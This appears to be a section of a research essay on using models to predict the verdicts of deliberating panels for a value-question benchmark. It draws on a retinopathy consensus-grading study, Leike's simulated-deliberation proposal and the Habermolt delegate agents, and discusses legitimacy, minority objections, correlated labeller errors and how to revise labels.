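The differences make sense given what each transcript contains. In a deletion debate, the people whose opinions decide the outcome argue openly for the outcome they want. Justices' questions at a hearing give only indirect evidence of a decision they will discuss later in private. A transcript of a public debate contains the speakers' arguments but not the audience's reactions. The audience test is the closest of the three to predicting how deliberation shifts opinion. Even with every argument available, none of the methods Han and colleagues tried got above 60%.

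### Consensus grades for eye disease

The closest working example of the whole sequence is the grading of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye on a five-point scale, from no disease to "proliferative", the most severe form, and they often disagree. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues built a model that predicts the grade a panel of specialists would agree on after discussion.

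They used three sets of images:

- A training set of 1,665,151 images had ordinary grades from eye doctors and from graders at screening centres.
- A tuning set of 3,737 images had consensus grades. Three retina specialists graded each image separately and then discussed every disagreement until they agreed.
- A test set of 1,958 images, from patients who appeared in neither of the other sets, had consensus grades from the same procedure.

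The model learned its weights only from the ordinary grades. The researchers used the tuning set, which was 0.22% as large as the training set, to choose the model's design and settings, such as image resolution and the thresholds between grades. A benchmark project could likewise train on many quick survey answers and use its deliberated verdicts to choose among the resulting models. It would then need a separate set of verdicts for the final test.

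The published tables allow a comparison with the persistence baseline, which here is the specialists' majority grade before they discussed the image. The figures cover the 1,813 test images clear enough to grade.

| | Same grade as the consensus | Moderate or worse cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no disease" | 82% | 0 of 210 | 0 |
| Specialists' majority before discussion | 94% | 185 of 210 | 10 |
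| Model | 86% | 204 of 210 | 123 |

The model matched the exact consensus grade less often than the specialists' first votes did, but it found 19 more of the images that the panel eventually judged to show at least moderate disease. It also raised many more false alarms, partly because Krause and colleagues deliberately set the thresholds so that a screening tool would miss few patients. Persistence also requires three specialists to look at every new image, while the model needs only the image. This is one of the few cases in which a model predicted deliberated verdicts on unseen items without any new human opinions about them.

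### What the small set contributed

The study doesn't show how much of the model's accuracy came from the 3,737 consensus grades, because Krause and colleagues didn't develop a comparison model in the same way with ordinary grades in the tuning set. They compared their model with an earlier one by area under the curve, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, this rose from 0.942 to 0.986. Higher image resolution accounts for 0.018 of the gain, and the rest came from a combination of other changes, including more training images and a newer network design.

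Consensus grades may help developers make better choices, though the evidence is indirect. When Krause and colleagues measured the model against consensus grades, higher resolution raised its score for detecting even mild disease from 0.952 to 0.984. When they measured it against the specialists' majority votes, the gain was less than 0.01. A developer who had only majority votes might have concluded that higher resolution was not worth the extra computation.

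Krause and colleagues left it to future work to train a model on the consensus grades themselves. This is more attractive now because models already trained on large amounts of other data need far fewer good labels, as Mallen and Belrose found with GPT-4o-mini.

When discussion changed the specialists' grade for an image, the new grade was usually more severe (97 of 113 images), often because one of them had noticed a tiny swelling in a blood vessel that others had missed. Through discussion, the specialists also identified dust spots on the camera lens that looked like disease, and defined the borders between grades more precisely. These changes all reflect regular patterns in the images, so a model may be able to learn them.

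Even this project did not keep all its standards fixed. The specialists defined macular oedema, a related condition, more broadly for the tuning set than for the test set. No second panel regraded the test images, so we don't know how often two panels would agree, or how closely a model could be expected to match one.

### How value questions differ

The archives differ from a benchmark of moral and policy questions in several ways that affect how well prediction might work.

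| | Supreme Court | Deletion debates | Eye images | Value benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past verdicts | About 1,000 recent decisions | More than 400,000 | About 5,700 consensus grades | 200 |
| Standards | Change with members and politics | Changed markedly within seven years | Fairly stable clinical scale | Likely to change with public opinion |
| A fact to be right about | Usually not | In part, such as whether sources exist | Yes | Often not |
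| Who decides | The same nine justices, until one leaves | Whichever editors turn up | Three retina specialists | Usually a new panel of citizens |

Adding more verdicts may not help much. Mayfield and Black found that 20 times as much training data improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the discussion already contained most of the answer. With roughly a thousand Supreme Court decisions, a model working from case documents and a hearing predicted only five more cases correctly than the base rate would.

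It probably matters more that the medical question has a factual answer. Ordinary graders and the specialist panel were looking for the same disease, so the ordinary grades were noisy versions of the consensus grades, and much of the noise cancels out over a million images. But averaging a million quick answers to a value question gives an accurate picture of what people think before deliberating, which may not be what they would conclude afterwards. Deliberation may also change answers in no consistent direction that a model could learn, as in the 2022 Meta poll, where disagreement rose on some questions and fell on others.

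The maintainers can choose who judges the items. A standing panel of nine people would make the benchmark more like the Supreme Court. Two hundred items would give 1,800 votes, from which a model could learn each member's habits. The labels would then reflect the opinions of those nine people, and the maintainers would need new verdicts when members left. With a new panel for every item, the verdicts would depend less on particular individuals, but the model would have to learn everything from the items.

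## Whether a predicted verdict can stand in for a deliberated one

Even if a model matched held-out panels as often as a second panel would, nobody would have discussed the items it labelled. How much that matters depends on how people use the labels. A researcher can use them to measure how closely AI systems agree with considered public opinion, and a developer can train a system on them. A public body could go further and treat them as the public's decision.

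In a hypothetical example, a benchmark includes the question of whether a company may sell a chatbot that imitates a customer's dead parent. No panel has discussed the question. A model predicts an 80% chance that a panel would find the sale acceptable, so the maintainers publish the label "acceptable".

### An estimate of what people would conclude

If the label is treated as an estimate, it means only that a panel would probably accept the chatbot. It is not itself the panel's acceptance, just as an exit poll can be right about who won an election but does not put the winner in office.

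In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Leike (2023), then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed using a language model to predict the results of human deliberation. Developers would record people deliberating on value questions, fine-tune the model on the records, simulate deliberations on new questions, and keep checking some results against real people. A reasonably representative panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while training an AI system can involve millions of judgments about values. Leike therefore presents the simulation as a much cheaper approximation, but wants people to keep making the important decisions.

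Without predictions, most of the 1,800 leftover items would get labels that involved no deliberation, such as a survey majority or the view of a developer's staff. Leike describes OpenAI employees who wrote the company's content policies and often disagreed about the details. The maintainers can test both kinds of label and the model's predictions against the same held-out deliberations, and the survey majority may prove the most accurate. They can also leave items unlabelled. If the model is the most accurate, they can publish its error rate beside its labels so users know how far to trust them.

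### What the exchange of reasons adds

Panel members hear one another's reasons and can object before they decide. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points to research on how people construct their preferences, and to the role that deliberative democrats think exchanging reasons plays in that process. If people form their views during the discussion, there may be no verdict for a model to find beforehand.

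Panels would accept a new item with some frequency, and if a model matched new panels 85% of the time, that would show such frequencies are predictable. But accuracy can't settle whether the prediction has any authority. People who value deliberation because it tends to produce better answers have good reason to rely on an accurate forecast. Others value deliberation because those affected take part in the decision, and even a perfect forecast doesn't provide that participation.

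*The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) argues that participants in AI development should help set the agenda, influence the result and have some recourse, and that replacing them with language models supports representation only very weakly. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) says its concerns would remain even if models overcame their technical limits. It also cites a warning that once predictions are cheap, letting people decide for themselves will seem increasingly costly. Maintainers who have accurate predicted labels might stop paying for panels. They could guard against this by committing in advance to a set number of new deliberations each year and by letting panel members propose items.

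For public decisions these objections seem decisive, and many people who build or defend simulations accept them. Jarrett and colleagues write that they train their agents for simulation and do not advocate using them in place of accountable people. They add that if the simulations are used to improve another task, real people must help evaluate that task. Some scholars of deliberation defend simulated discussions as a complement to real ones. A health official might use one early in an epidemic to draft a document for communities to criticise, but should not just adopt its conclusion. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly argues that AI should help citizens express their own views and understand one another's, not speak for them.

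In research, careful wording can solve much of the problem. Flechtner argues that simulated deliberation differs in kind from real deliberation because the agents lack the diversity of perspectives that makes deliberation valuable. That is a good reason not to write that "a simulated panel of citizens decided" something. It is a weaker objection to reporting an 80% chance of acceptance, which doesn't imply that anyone deliberated.

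Training is harder to classify as low or high stakes, because a single label matters little but thousands of them can shape how a chatbot answers millions of people who never agreed to them. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) argues that if nobody can replicate a computation in practice, nobody can justify it to a user, which can undermine the legitimacy of high-stakes decisions. Maintainers can make replication possible by publishing a small labelling model and its training data. But rerunning the model would only show a user that it produces "acceptable" again, without explaining why that is the right answer.

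Leike suggests letting users challenge a chatbot's answer by pressing a button in the chatbot to start a simulated deliberation, which they could read and join. If the result contradicted the chatbot's answer, the case could go to human review.

### Agents that represent particular people

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, explore a stronger use, in which agents deliberate for absent users. On their public platform, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and can then join discussions without them. The agents write and rank candidate statements, and the platform publishes the winner as the group's consensus. This gives people a say in decisions they would otherwise have missed.

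Any authority such an agent has comes from its user, who appoints it and can inspect, edit or withdraw what it submits. Benchmark labels lack that authority because no citizen has appointed the model to speak for them. User control is also a weak safeguard in practice, since only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions had ever revised one. Low and colleagues warn that agents could misrepresent people while creating an appearance of broad participation, and that the people affected might not notice.

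### Arguments that no panel has heard

Suppose a real panel discusses a chatbot that imitates a customer's dead parent. One member points out that the company can raise the price whenever it likes, and that a grieving customer may pay anything to avoid losing a parent a second time. If no panel in the training data discussed anything similar, the model had little chance of predicting how this argument would affect the verdict.

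A panel may raise unexpected arguments. If the maintainers chose the held-out items at random, the measured error rate already includes the effect of such arguments, because some of the panels for those items raised them. That rate is enough for a researcher who wants an overall figure, but it doesn't cover arguments that depend on later events or new products, and it doesn't show whether the prediction for a particular item is likely to be wrong.

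Models can also search for arguments before they label anything. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) notes that open-ended prompts let models produce arguments and counterarguments that nobody could list in advance. In the Korean policy debates, the number of distinct reasons the agents gave nearly doubled over three rounds. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to raise arguments and perspectives rather than to represent the public.

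Maintainers could generate arguments for every remaining item, then send panels the items whose main arguments had not come up in any earlier deliberation. A model might well generate the point about prices. Predicting how much weight people would give it is harder, and Leike lists simulating how people change their minds as one of the proposal's technical weaknesses. Generating more arguments is not enough for a public decision, because people with an objection can reasonably expect to make it themselves and hear an answer.

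### Minority objections

The label "acceptable" doesn't show whether anyone disagreed, whether it was predicted or came from a real panel's majority vote. The obvious remedy in both cases is to publish the distribution of opinions and the main objections with the label. This matters especially in training, because a system trained on the label alone isn't taught to mention the objections to a customer.

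The remedy works less well for predictions. A panel member who loses the vote can explain their objection and complain if the report distorts it, but a predicted minority of 20% includes nobody who can do either. In the consensus experiments that Bakker describes, the dissent of people left out of the group statement showed that something was missing.

Models may also make different people sound alike. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average text similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase.

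Leike acknowledges that ordinary voting tends to give too little weight to strongly held minority views. One alternative in the proposal is quadratic voting, in which people can use credits to cast extra votes on issues they care about, and the credits required rise steeply with each vote. Simulated voters, unlike real ones, could not secretly trade votes. But a label produced this way would not predict the verdict of a panel that decides by simple majority, so the maintainers would have to use quadratic voting in their real panels too.

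### When the labeller and the tested system share errors

On yes-or-no items, a labelling model and a tested system that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the tested system gets credit for the shared mistake. Let *a* be the share of items on which the label differs from the panel's verdict, *b* the share on which the tested system differs from it, and *s* the share on which both do. Then

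score against the labels = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*s*

Suppose that yes-or-no labels are wrong on 10% of items, and that two systems are each wrong on 15%. Both systems would score 85% against correct labels. If the first system's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels, both are wrong on 1.5% of items and the system scores 78%. If the second system's errors correlate with the label errors at 0.21, both are wrong on about 3.75% of items and the system scores 82.5%. The second system scores 4.5 points higher only because it shares more of the labels' errors.

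A correlation of 0.21 is realistic for some tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports this average correlation among ten language models acting as judges, which made them about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored shared errors. Labelling each item by a vote of ten models would therefore help less than a vote of ten independent judges.

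Choosing a labeller from a different company may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture, but also when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. Even a different type of judge can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and language models agreed with each other more than with the reference labels, and that language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

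Some of this overlap may come from the reference labels. If a single panel departs from the usual verdict on 11% of items, two models that always predict the usual verdict will both be marked wrong on exactly those items.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and identify their shared mistakes. Held-out deliberations can serve as that set. Using them with a separate correction for each tested system largely resolves the objection for research use. The problem is worse in training because a system trained on the labels learns their mistakes and then scores well for repeating them. Its developer needs deliberated verdicts that neither the labeller nor the system has learned from.

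### When a panel rejects a published label

Suppose a customer objects to the label "acceptable" and the maintainers send the chatbot item to a panel of five. The members find the argument about prices persuasive and reject the chatbot by 4 to 1.

One panel's rejection of the chatbot doesn't show that the model was badly calibrated, since the model gave rejection a 20% chance. It also doesn't show that most panels would reject the chatbot. If two panels agree on 80% of items, and panels depart from the majority verdict equally often on every item, the model's prediction implied an 89% chance that most panels would accept the chatbot. By Bayes' rule, one rejection lowers that chance to about 50%, and a second panel's rejection would lower it to about 11%.

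The maintainers should still change the label to "unacceptable" straight away, because the old label was a prediction of a panel's verdict and they now have a real one. Most items in the deliberated subset also rest on a single panel. But this item is a good candidate for a second panel because the odds are now even. The public record should keep the old label and show the basis for the new one.

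| | Before the panel | After the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Basis | Prediction, with model version and date | One panel of five, 4 to 1, with date |
| Chance that another panel would accept | 80% | About 50% |
| Main objection | None recorded | The company could exploit grief by raising the price |
| Reason for review | None | A customer's objection |

The maintainers should leave this item out when they estimate the model's error rate, because it was reviewed in response to a complaint rather than chosen at random.

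The panel's argument may also apply to other items. Suppose the maintainers find 12 more products that a customer could hardly bear to lose, all with a predicted label of "acceptable". Reversing all 12 labels would treat one panel's reasoning as if 12 other panels had reached the same verdict. It would be better to withdraw the labels and send four of the items, chosen at random, to panels. If most of the four panels also say "unacceptable", the other eight items should stay unlabelled until a retrained model passes a test on similar ones. Retraining can also change unrelated labels, so the maintainers should publish a list of every change.

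When a user corrects a Habermolt agent, the agent's notes and future contributions change, but its past contributions to similar discussions do not. Low and colleagues want each contribution to be traceable to the notes that shaped it. They also suggest asking whether the agent was wrong or the user has changed their mind. A benchmark needs the same distinction, because a label that was right in 2026 may be wrong in 2029. In that case, the maintainers should date the old label instead of recording it as an error.

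Published scores need version numbers for the same reason. Suppose system A scored 85.2% and system B 84.4% on all 2,000 items, and panels later reverse all 13 labels. If A answered "acceptable" on those 13 items and B answered "unacceptable", A falls to 84.55% and B rises to 85.05%, putting B ahead. The maintainers can calculate this only if they kept each system's answers. If they kept only the totals, they can still warn readers that each score may be wrong by up to 0.65 points. The maintainers should keep the original scores available and label them with the earlier version.

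A developer who trained a system on the old labels would have to test it on the affected items and probably retrain it, because editing the benchmark doesn't change the system. If a regulator had licensed such chatbots because of the label, it would have to reopen the decision, and people harmed in the meantime could reasonably ask who had made that decision. Leike concedes that a simulated public leaves nobody to blame, but its operators can read the discussion to see what went wrong, then debug the system or update its training data.
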